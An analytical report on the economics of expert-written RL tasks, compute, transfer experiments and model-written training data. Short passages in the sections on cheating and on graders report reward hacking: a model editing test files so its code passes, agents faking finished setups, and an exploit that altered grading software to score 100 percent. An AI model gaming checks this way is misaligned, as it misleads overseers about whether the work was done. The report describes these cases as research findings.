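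These swings only partly affect large developers. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, and it must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a laboratory has committed to paying for chips, running RL on them when customers aren't using them costs little extra. The laboratory then needs enough good tasks to use the spare capacity. A glut of chips therefore makes experts more valuable to a laboratory, even if their hourly rate stays the same.

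A compute shortage has the opposite effect, and it can hide the problem that the pessimists worry about. If compute had become 20 percent more expensive in the first year of the worked example, instead of 30 percent cheaper, the cost of a gain would have risen from $100 to $117, and labor's share would have fallen from 20 percent to 18. Someone watching only labor's share that year would wrongly conclude that experts were becoming less of a constraint.

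The price of a given result can fall even when chips get no cheaper, because models use them more efficiently. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that lower prices combined with better efficiency made this possible without reducing its margins. Gundlach and colleagues measured even faster price declines. The price of a result from expert labor doesn't fall this way, except where experts can use the same models to work faster.

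### Labor's share under each definition

For the argument about slowing progress, it is most useful to compare spending on experts with everything a laboratory spends on research compute, because a better model takes failed experiments as well as a final run. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to spend roughly 8 to 20 percent as much on experts and environments as on research compute, so the 20 percent in the worked example is at the high end. These figures come from leaked plans and press estimates, and no company has published the number. Salaried staff are a separate expense, and at MiniMax and Z.ai they cost more than a quarter as much as research compute.

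In the table, each share is labor's part of the sum of labor and the thing it is compared with.

| What counts as labor, and what it is compared with | Year | Labor's share | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all training text from scratch, against training cost | 2016–2024 | 91% to 99.9% | Replacement cost | Kandpal and Raffel |
| 600 annotations at $100, against SkyRL-SQL's final training | Undated | 99% | Assumed price | Zhu and Kang |
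| 140,000 samples at $100, against MiniMax-M1's RL compute | 2025 | 97% | Assumed price | Zhu and Kang |
| Labeling companies' revenue, against six final training runs | 2024 | 76% | Estimate from mismatched totals | Zhu and Kang |
| One task at $200 to $2,000, against $2,400 of compute | 2026 | 8% to 45% | Reported prices, estimated compute | Barber and Denain |
| All "other" costs, against R&D compute (MiniMax, Z.ai) | 2025 | 38%, 21% | Ceiling | Epoch AI |
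| All staff, against R&D compute (MiniMax, Z.ai) | 2025 | 25%, 28% | Company accounts; salaries, not data work | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's data costs, within training and data | 2024 | 17% | Leaked forecasts | PC Gamer; *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* |
| OpenAI's experts and environments, against training | 2025 | 10% | Leaked plans | ForkLog; The Decoder |
| $1 billion for Anthropic's environments, against R&D compute | 2025–2026 | 8% to 20% | Discussed, not confirmed | Barber and Denain; Epoch AI; Tom's Hardware |
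| OpenAI's experts and environments, against average yearly compute for all uses | 2030 | Under 5% | Leaked plans from different years | ForkLog; Tom's Hardware |
| Everything OpenAI buys except compute, within all spending | 2026–2030 | 23% | Ceiling | Tom's Hardware |

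## Whether expert-built tasks carry over to new skills and later models

How fast a laboratory's spending on experts has to grow depends on how many skills a model gains from each batch of expert work and how many later models can still learn from it. The amount spent in one year doesn't determine that growth rate.

Suppose $1 million of RL tasks teaches a model one skill, such as reconciling invoices, and a developer wants the model to have 100 skills. If practice at one skill does nothing for the others, the tasks cost $100 million, and the total grows in proportion to the number of skills. If a single batch taught every skill, the total would stay at $1 million however many skills the developer wanted. The actual cost is presumably in between. If each doubling of the number of skills raised the total by half, 100 skills would cost about $15 million and 1,000 skills about $57 million, or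 $57,000 each.

In that middle case, the average cost keeps falling because each new skill builds on a larger stock of old ones. A constant amount of carry-over would help much less. If the tasks for one skill also gave five other skills a tenth of the benefit each, the developer would need a third fewer expert hours per gain, but this saving would not grow as the developer added more skills.

### Patel's dilemma

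In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that heavy spending on RL environments is hard to reconcile with a belief that general AI is close. He defines general AI as systems that could fully automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Laboratories currently pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, they will pick up these skills themselves, and training them in advance is pointless. If they won't, general AI isn't imminent, because most jobs depend on skills that nobody can train into a model beforehand.

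Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the same dinner told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and building a new training pipeline for every small task in every workplace isn't worthwhile. On this view, the need for expert labor grows with the number of workplaces as well as the number of skills.

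Some people tell Patel that laboratories need training on expert-built tasks to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher wouldn't need training in making PowerPoint slides. Others say that it is cheaper to build in a skill once than to have a model learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for skills that are particular to one company.

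The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it ignores the years before AI can learn on the job as well as people do. Patel himself expects on-the-job learning to arrive gradually, with early versions in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. A $500 task that helps sell a model next spring can pay for itself long before then, so buying such tasks reveals little about when a laboratory expects general AI. Long-range spending plans are better evidence for his point. OpenAI's reported plan to spend $8 billion on experts and environments by 2030 would be odd if it expected its models to be teaching themselves by then.

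Patel also assumes that a model trained on specific tasks learns only those tasks. If enough varied practice makes a model better at unfamiliar work, buying tasks is a way to build a general learner.

### Amodei's reply

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why companies were building so many environments if models could soon learn on the fly. Amodei compared the work to early pretraining. He said OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide scrape of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which is a crude linear regression.

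Amodei thinks RL is on the same path, from math contests to code to many other tasks. He said Anthropic gathers environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover particular skills. He also thinks models already learn a good deal from their context, the text they can take in at once. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He expects broad training and learning from context to produce most of the economic value even if models never learn on the job in Patel's sense, though he thinks there is a good chance they will within a year or two.

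Amodei's expectation that RL will generalize is a real alternative to Patel's two outcomes, but the comparison with GPT-2 leaves out cost. The web's text already existed, whereas a laboratory has to buy most of the variety in its RL tasks. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, which the largest laboratories can afford. A hundred million tasks would cost at least $20 billion. Nobody has shown whether RL will generalize as Amodei expects, or how many tasks that would take.

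Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that all of Amodei's answers to Patel rest on a weak analogy with GPT-2. He argues that companies would have demonstrated broad carry-over after more than a year of heavy RL if they had it. He thinks models get good at what they practice. The internet contains a huge amount of actual code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion, but Reed doubts that the same training could produce a program that wins. Better evidence has come out, though, since he wrote this in May 2026.

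### What the transfer experiments found

Small models give mixed results. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on different categories of computer-generated puzzles. The copy trained on games did poorly at games but improved by 21.8 percent on algebra and 13.1 percent on puzzles about cognition. The training also rewarded the right answer format, which the models learned quickly, so better formatting may account for some of the gain.

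Training on a narrow set of tasks can also make a model worse at others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained in one environment usually improved in others as well. But after training on BabyAI, a game about following simple instructions in a grid, models with 7 billion weights scored 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online store, down from 28.59, because they often failed to use the actions that the store allowed. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual puzzles and games, found that training on geometry hurt performance on other tasks and that little carried over between games with many turns. Training had taught some models a default strategy that suited one setting but not another. A developer with too narrow a set of tasks might have to buy more to undo the damage.

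Researchers only partly understand what makes practice carry over. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) credits environments that give the agent rich information about their current state and demand complex planning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions, with RL on command-line data alone. The model's score rose by 14.2 points on that data and by 5.0 to 11.8 points on software engineering, web search and tool use. But these other gains appeared within ten training steps, which seems fast for learning how computers behave, so the model may have been learning what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

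Amodei told Patel that models already generalize substantially from work that a program can check to work that it can't. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares RL on math problems with RL on ordinary chat prompts, and automatic answer checking with a reward model's judgment, is less encouraging. Models trained on chat prompts with a reward model became about as good at math and code as models trained on math problems with checked answers. Training with an answer checker improved responses to open-ended requests, but the gains soon leveled off with either kind of prompt. The experiments mostly used models with 4 to 8 billion weights giving single answers, so larger models may do better.

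If RL on chat prompts can improve a model's math, RL is probably drawing out what the model learned in pretraining. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, uses this to explain why training on math, code and science carries over well, since text about those subjects makes up a large part of the pretraining data. By the same reasoning, a few expert tasks may help a model a lot in programming but much less in a job that little has been written about.

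### Experiments with expert-built tasks

Surge AI has published the most relevant experiments on larger models. It sells expert-written tasks, so it benefits from showing that they carry over.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no programming. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real code repositories, still rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. It ran formal tests in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 38 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost between $73,000 and $726,000.

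Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, apparently describe the same run and also report a gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The result is impressive for so few tasks, but it comes from one run on one model. The researchers also didn't spend the same budget on programming tasks for comparison, so the office tasks may have been an inefficient way to improve programming.

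Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used 1,700 programming tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights. The model went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each, making about 13,800 attempts in total, compared with 5.3 million in DeepSeek's run. Scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six coding benchmarks they tried, four of which came out after Surge had collected the tasks. The 20-point gain represents only four more tasks solved, five instead of one, on a 20-task benchmark.

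Training on so few tasks could help because the untrained model was already close to succeeding. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything in a 20-item specification but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, the model checked its work against the whole specification more often. A model that already did this reliably would have less to learn from the same tasks.

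*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) provides the best test of what carries over, because it trained separate copies of one NVIDIA model on five kinds of expert-built task. The table shows some of the results. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

| Training tasks | Test | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
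| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a harness used for training | +6.3 (+2.4 to +10.6) |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a different harness | +1.6 (−2.2 to +5.4) |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified, another coding test | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.8) |
| Reading charts | Chartography, with tools for measuring charts | +11.2 (+7.5 to +15.0) |
| Reading charts | Chartography, without tools | +0.2 (−2.6 to +2.8) |
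| Using office software | AutomationBench, a test of office automation | +12.7 (+9.3 to +16.2) |
| Answering questions about PDFs | AutomationBench | +8.0 (+5.2 to +11.0) |

The copy trained on PDFs was not trained on office software, yet it gained nearly two thirds as much on AutomationBench as the copy that was. It had learned to look for information before acting, and it opened the relevant spreadsheets more often. But it also broke at least one of the task's rules 40.0 percent of the time, up from 34.7 percent. The copy trained on office software broke rules less often than before because its tasks, unlike the PDF tasks, penalized forbidden changes.

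The chart results support the same conclusion. Training taught the model to measure charts with code, which didn't help once the tools were gone. The programming gain also shrank in a different harness, to a level that chance could explain. Mehta and colleagues reported a 14.6-point gain for Kimi on the same benchmark in a harness the model hadn't trained in, but they compared the trained model's score with a publicly reported one instead of their own run of the untrained model. On DeepSWE, their own run scored 4.5 points below the public score, so the two baselines can differ by a fair amount.

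The skills that carry over in these experiments seem to be working habits, such as finding the data, rereading the instructions and testing the result. None of the experiments trained a model on legal work and then tested it on medicine, where an expert's knowledge matters more than good habits. If habits make up two thirds of the cost of teaching a skill and a developer pays for them only once, then in the example with $1 million skills, 100 skills would cost about $34 million and 1,000 skills about $334 million. That is a large saving, but the cost still grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills.

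### How long a task stays useful

Expert-built tasks can also carry over from one model to the next, until the model's success rate on a task nears 70 percent and the laboratory may drop it. A model can still learn from a task at that rate. If it makes eight attempts, all of them succeed only 6 percent of the time, so there is nearly always a failure to compare with a success. The laboratory presumably drops the task because the model would learn more from a harder one with the same computing power.

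At the other end of the range, if the model solves a task 2 percent of the time, it has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but only a 15 percent chance in eight. Mehta and colleagues avoided some of this waste by giving partial credit. An attempt's score was the share of the new requirements it met, or zero if it broke a feature that had worked before. Attempts that fell short could then receive different scores, so the model could start learning from a task earlier.

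How many models a task can serve depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose the first model succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time, each new model triples the odds of success, and the task stops being useful once the success rate passes 70 percent. The next four models succeed about 6, 16, 36 and 62 percent of the time, and the one after that passes 70 percent. The task has then served five models, the number of uses Erdil and colleagues assumed. If each new model multiplies the odds by ten, the task serves only three.

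Fast progress therefore makes expert work more expensive per year. A laboratory that keeps 100,000 tasks in use at $600 each spends $60 million a year if each task lasts a year, but $240 million if each lasts three months, because it has to replace them four times as often.

A task that has become too easy for RL can still have some value. Barber and Denain report that laboratories also save successful attempts and use them as examples for supervised training. One founder said companies behind the leaders tend to be more interested in this use than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. A newly pretrained model also needs post-training, so old tasks can help bring it up to its predecessor's level.

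Some kinds of task are worth less from the start. Another founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities, and one interviewee thought that demand for math might be shrinking. The survey's claim that math carries over strongly may not conflict with this, because its examples are harder math and science questions, while laboratories increasingly want models that do office work. Math problems don't involve searching an inbox or following company policy, so they probably offer little practice in the habits that helped on AutomationBench.

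### Exclusive tasks and copied outputs

The four- to fivefold price of exclusive rights is weak evidence that laboratories believe good tasks give them an advantage over their rivals, because a vendor that sells to one customer gives up its sales to all the others. If it would otherwise have had four or five customers, the higher price only replaces the lost revenue. Laboratories are also making more tasks themselves, which is better evidence that they value secrecy. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing", and Barber and Denain say that one reason is to keep training priorities confidential.

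Exclusive rights don't stop a rival from training its own model on the finished model's answers, a method called distillation. Ritchie and colleagues did something similar with Kimi K2.6, another company's model. Their own model rarely completed a whole office task at first, so they began with supervised training on 3,000 of Kimi's attempts that scored above 0.9. At 80,000 to 100,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, 3,000 attempts cost about $4,000, though rereading and discarded attempts would add to that. This is a small fraction of what the 363 tasks would have cost.

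They still needed the tasks and graders to tell good attempts from bad ones, and they don't report how much of the improvement came from the copied attempts. A rival that learns by imitation may also remain weaker than the original, as DeepMind's first Go network, which learned by imitation, was weaker than the version that practiced against itself.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much copying reduces the return on expert data. Patel says the three leading companies trade places every month or so, and suggests that rumors, reverse engineering or hiring one another's staff may be keeping any of them from pulling ahead. Buying tasks from the same vendors could have the same effect.

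The return on expert-built tasks depends on how long the advantage lasts. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 million for exclusive tasks that earn it an extra $20 million a month until rivals catch up. It breaks even after five months, but loses $40 million if rivals catch up in three. If it instead paid $25 million to share the same tasks with other buyers and earned $10 million a month for three months, it would make $5 million. Fast copying therefore discourages laboratories from paying for exclusive expert work, even though that work ends up improving several companies' models.

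## What experiments show when models write tasks and labels

A model might write tasks for far less than an expert charges. An experiment with model-written data has to measure how many human hours the data saved and whether the trained model ended up as good as it would have with human work. Most published studies measure one of these much better than the other.

### Model judgments in place of human ones

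Developers first tried replacing human labelers with models on comparisons, the work InstructGPT's 40 contractors did when they ranked answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic model to be less harmful without using any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles and had a model make about 183,000 comparisons, each time picking which of two answers better fitted a principle. For helpfulness, Anthropic still used about 135,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers comparing the finished models preferred the one trained on the principles to one trained on human labels of harm.

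In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test. They trained one summarization model on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences. Human raters preferred the first model's summaries to those of the model before this training 73 percent of the time, and the second model's 71 percent of the time. They had no overall preference between the two trained models. Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's label cost less than a tenth as much as a person's.

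This clearly succeeded on both counts, but the judgments were ones that most adults can make within a few minutes. Developers have since extended the method to fields where most adults can't judge the answers, and some of the human work has moved from judging answers to writing the criteria. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of medical answers, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

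*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) compares robots trained on expert demonstrations with robots trained on model-selected data. People recorded the demonstrations by steering robots through tasks by remote control. For the model-selected data, robots worked on their own and a model picked out the good attempts. With 20 to 100 examples of either kind, the robots trained on model-selected attempts did about as well as those trained on human demonstrations, or better. But the researchers tested each trained robot in only 20 trials. At a 50 percent success rate, the standard error of each measured rate is about 11 points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

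### Tasks made by breaking working code

A judge model is useful only after someone has written a task. The cheapest way to write tasks in bulk is to start from existing software. A developer takes a working code repository with tests, has a model insert a bug, and runs the tests. If some of them now fail, the task is to fix the bug, the tests grade the fix, and the original code proves that a solution exists.

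Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made about 50,000 tasks this way from 128 repositories for roughly $1,400, or about three cents per task. Laboratories pay $200 to $2,000 for each commissioned task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the savings to thousands of tasks in the same repository sharing a single copy of the environment. An open model with 32 billion weights, trained on about 5,000 solutions to such tasks, fixed 40 percent of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written those solutions, so some of the gain came from copying a stronger model. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much the same model would have gained from tasks commissioned from experts.

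Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks made by inserting bugs. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 each would cost $160 million. The Qwen developers hid the test files that exposed each bug so that the model couldn't work backwards from them, and gave it a written description of the problem instead.

Nearly all the human labor in these tasks was done earlier, by programmers who wrote the code and its tests for their own reasons, just as people wrote the web pages that developers use for pretraining. The method doesn't carry over to medicine because hospitals have no comparable collection of treatment plans with automatic tests. It also yields mostly bug fixes, whereas AI laboratories increasingly pay for tasks that involve design decisions or several pieces of office software.

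Some researchers get around the lack of existing answers by having a model invent the facts as well. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an AI agent takes a real data-science problem, keeps only its structure, and makes up a hidden rule that links the inputs to the answers. A program then uses that rule to generate data with the answers included, so nobody has to label it. But the process starts from real tasks that people selected, and it only works for subjects where invented facts are as good to practice on as real ones.

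### Tasks a model invents for itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a starting collection of tasks. The model wrote a small program and an input, and a computer ran the program to find the output. The model then had to work out the program, input or output from the other two. On math and coding tests, it did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

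Running a program settles what it outputs. It is harder to check a task such as moving money between two apps, because a model that writes the instructions may not know whether anyone can carry them out. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, deal with this by making the model that writes a task complete it first:

1. The proposer, one copy of a language model, explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out.
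2. The software saves the state of the environment at the end, along with its state after each subtask the proposer marked on the way.
3. The solver, another copy, starts from the same point, sees only the task's description, and makes several attempts.
4. A program compares the solver's final state with the saved one. A match earns full credit, and a failed attempt earns the share of subtasks it completed.
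5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, plus smaller bonuses for useful subtasks and varied actions.

The main part of the proposer's reward is 1 − |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the solver's success rate. This equals 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0.2 when it succeeds 90 percent of the time. So as the solver gets better, training pushes the proposer toward harder tasks, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it.

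Liu and colleagues compared this method with RL on human-made tasks in three simulated environments: a text-based household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a set of phone and office apps (AppWorld). The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model completed. The AppWorld model had 30 billion weights and the other two had 4 billion each.

| Test | Before training | Model-made tasks | Human-made tasks | Model-made, then human-made |
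|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| AppWorld | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |

The model-made tasks produced 84 to 92 percent of the gain from human-made tasks. On AppWorld, the 3-point gap is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. These results are the best evidence so far that a model can write useful multi-step tasks. Generating AppWorld's data reportedly took five months of human effort, so using model-made tasks could save a lot of labor.

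In the last column, models trained on both kinds of task beat those trained on only one, which suggests that they learn somewhat different things from each. But the combined runs included 200 extra steps of training on model-made tasks, so some of the gain may come from the additional compute.

People had built all three environments before the experiment began, and Liu and colleagues still had to write the rules for deciding when two states match. In the household simulation, for instance, it doesn't matter which of two identical apples the model picks up. The method cuts the human hours for each extra task to nearly zero but doesn't reduce the hours for each new environment. A faithful copy of Slack might support thousands of model-made tasks, but somebody would still have to pay the $300,000 for the copy.

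### Faulty and unsolvable tasks

A generated task has to be solvable, different from the others and suited to the model's current ability, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A task can fail to meet any of these requirements without anyone noticing.

Liu and colleagues tested a variant in which the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment without trying them, and the program took the solver's most common final state as the right answer. On ScienceWorld, the solver trained this way completed 4.8 percent of the test tasks, down from 7 percent before any training. It completed 24.7 percent when the proposer had to carry out its own tasks, and adding credit for subtasks raised that to 42.9 percent. The first variant probably did badly because a weak solver's most common answer is often wrong, so the training rewarded it for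 repeating its mistakes.

One founder told Barber and Denain that when a model fails every attempt at a task, a second person has to solve it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. This takes as long as the task takes a skilled person, which might be a full working day. The tasks that need this check are also the ones a laboratory most needs, because the model can't yet do them, so automation saves the least human time on the most valuable tasks.

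Explorer-Zero avoids the problem by having the proposer finish each task first. This limits it to tasks the model can do at least occasionally, while a tax lawyer can write a problem that no current model has solved.

### Faulty graders

For a task without an exact rule or existing tests, somebody has to write the grader. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They gave a model a task and its starting files, but no solution, and asked it to write a program that judges attempts. They compared its verdicts with the official grader's on attempts whose quality they had checked.

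They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the fraction of attempts on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. Suppose 100 of 200 attempts are correct, and a grader rejects all the wrong ones but accepts only 45 of the right ones. It agrees with the truth on 145 attempts, or 72.5 percent. It would agree on 50 percent by chance, so kappa is 0.45.

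Zhang and colleagues' system scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, a test built on customer-service conversations, and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. But it scored 0.55 on a set of science tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line. On Terminal-Bench, its graders accepted 45 percent of solutions known to be correct.

If a grader rejects every correct attempt, the laboratory wastes the compute it spends training on that task. At the $2,400 per task that Erdil and colleagues estimated, 1,000 tasks of which 55 percent had such graders would waste about $1.3 million. The laboratory could save most of that if it dropped every task that no attempt had passed after the first round, but it would also lose sound tasks that were just hard.

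Graders may not improve automatically with each new model. With the same system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 on Terminal-Bench and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.68. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the more capable model overall, but it also failed to deliver any grader for the 47 banking tasks on τ²-bench. These are single runs on small sets of tasks, so the exact ranking means little.

The quality of the graders also depended on rules that people had written down. On τ²-bench, the system could look up several hundred airline and banking rules, such as how many free bags a customer's membership allows. Without these rules, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.47. A task's instructions rarely include such rules because people in the field take them for granted. Paying an expert to write them once and using them in many graders is a promising way for a laboratory to save hours, but somebody has to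 keep the rules up to date and write new ones for each field.

Human-made graders can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues recount that when 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61 percent for tests that could reject a valid solution, and OpenAI discarded 68 percent of the tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and a year later researchers found that the tests for 26 of them accepted wrong solutions. One exploit scored 100 percent on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official graders ran inside software that the model could alter.

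On Terminal-Bench, the official graders mostly erred by accepting wrong work, while the model-written ones mostly erred by rejecting correct work. A laboratory could therefore run both and send only the disagreements to an expert. If the two disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the expert would check only that fifth, although errors that both graders made would get through. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet used their graders to train a model, so nobody knows how good a grader must be for a model trained with it to match one trained with expert-written graders.

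### Cheating and repetition

A model can also learn during training to exploit weaknesses in its grader. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test files to make its code pass instead of fixing the code. Anthropic reduced this in its next models by improving the environments and monitoring the training, which took skilled people's time.

When a model also builds the environment, it can take shortcuts at that stage too. The Qwen developers found that agents setting up code repositories exploited superficial checks, making unfinished setups look finished. Every automated stage therefore needs its own check, and someone has to verify that the last check works unless it is an exact rule.

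Models also repeat themselves. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), an agent first used each piece of software and wrote a few difficult tasks for it, and another model then wrote many more in the same style. When simply asked for more tasks, the model often produced near-duplicates, so the researchers showed it every earlier task instruction before asking for the next one. This works well for a thousand tasks. With 10,000 tasks of 100 tokens each, the list alone would reach a million tokens, about as much as current models can read at once.

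Model-made problems can also repeat each other in less obvious ways, which can show up in test results. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used models to make coding problems harder, then trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the versions it had written itself. On both public tests, the model did best when trained on a mix of these problems and the originals. On a set of problems that another model had made harder in the same way, it did best when trained on the new problems alone. Practice on model-made problems seems to help most with other model-made problems, so a study that tests only on those will overstate how many expert tasks model-made ones can replace.

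### Training on a model's own output

The best-known warning about model-written data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

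When each model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. If a model includes a fact in an average of one passage out of 10,000 and writes 10,000 passages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. The next model then can't learn the fact, and neither can any later one. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple linear model, let *E* be the error after training on the real data alone. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. If the new data joins a growing pool, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool, and its noise adds just *E*/*n*²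 to the error. The total is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*. After five generations, the error is 5*E* with replacement and about 1.46*E* with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models and image models.

This reply shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that model-written text is useful. In the formula, the error is lowest with the real data alone, and each added batch of model output raises it slightly, because that output contains no information that wasn't in the model's training data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic, finding that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

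RL tasks differ from text because running a program or checking a simulator's final state gives information that the model didn't supply. A model can therefore improve by training on its own attempts, as Go programs did through self-play. This outside check is missing when the same model writes the task, the answer and the grader. Human review and human-written rules also bring in outside information, so the remaining expert hours may matter more than one would expect from their number.

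### What developers report

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek filters weak models' output and poor machine translation out of its pretraining text, on the grounds that such text mostly repeats existing information and may do harm over a long run. It has also brought in more experts to define what counts as good data. But for post-training, it relies heavily on automatically produced tasks.

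To make a programming task, one DeepSeek agent checks whether a project can run in isolation and picks a starting point. Another builds the environment and the tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, an inspector reviews their work and the environment, and a repair agent fixes the problems the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness, and rechecks each task whenever it enters a new training run. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better tasks and environments, although it calls the model's ability to write tasks "far from perfect".

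People are still involved at the start of the process. DeepSeek takes many of its tasks from work that employees and outside partners did with its models, especially where the model failed. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which covers a model for scientific work, describes turning instructions contributed by a community of users into tasks. Neither developer reports the cost of a task or the human hours behind it, or compares its tasks with commissioned ones.

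Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus of November 2026 that it increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It also said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Since April, Claude's internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock compensation.

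The prospectus statement is good evidence that Anthropic uses model-written data on a meaningful scale, since a company can face legal claims over false statements in one. It is weak evidence about expert labor, because processing data could mean removing duplicates from web pages, which experts never did. The statement doesn't give the share of training data that Claude wrote, the number of outside experts Anthropic still pays, or the hours they spend per task. Anthropic's own headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so faster work has not led to a smaller staff so far. The company also had an incentive to tell investors that each Claude model speeds up development of the next.

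OpenAI still seems to want human judgment, given its ban on AI help for contractors and its plan to spend billions on experts.

### One large drop or a continuing fall?

In programming, human hours per task have fallen by a very large factor because old code supplied both the answers and the graders, but this looks like a one-time drop. Once an extra task needs almost no human time, the remaining hours go into new environments and kinds of work that no test suite covers, and there is no evidence that those hours are shrinking every year. In medicine and law, experts have mostly stopped grading individual attempts and write grading criteria instead, which is also a one-time change.

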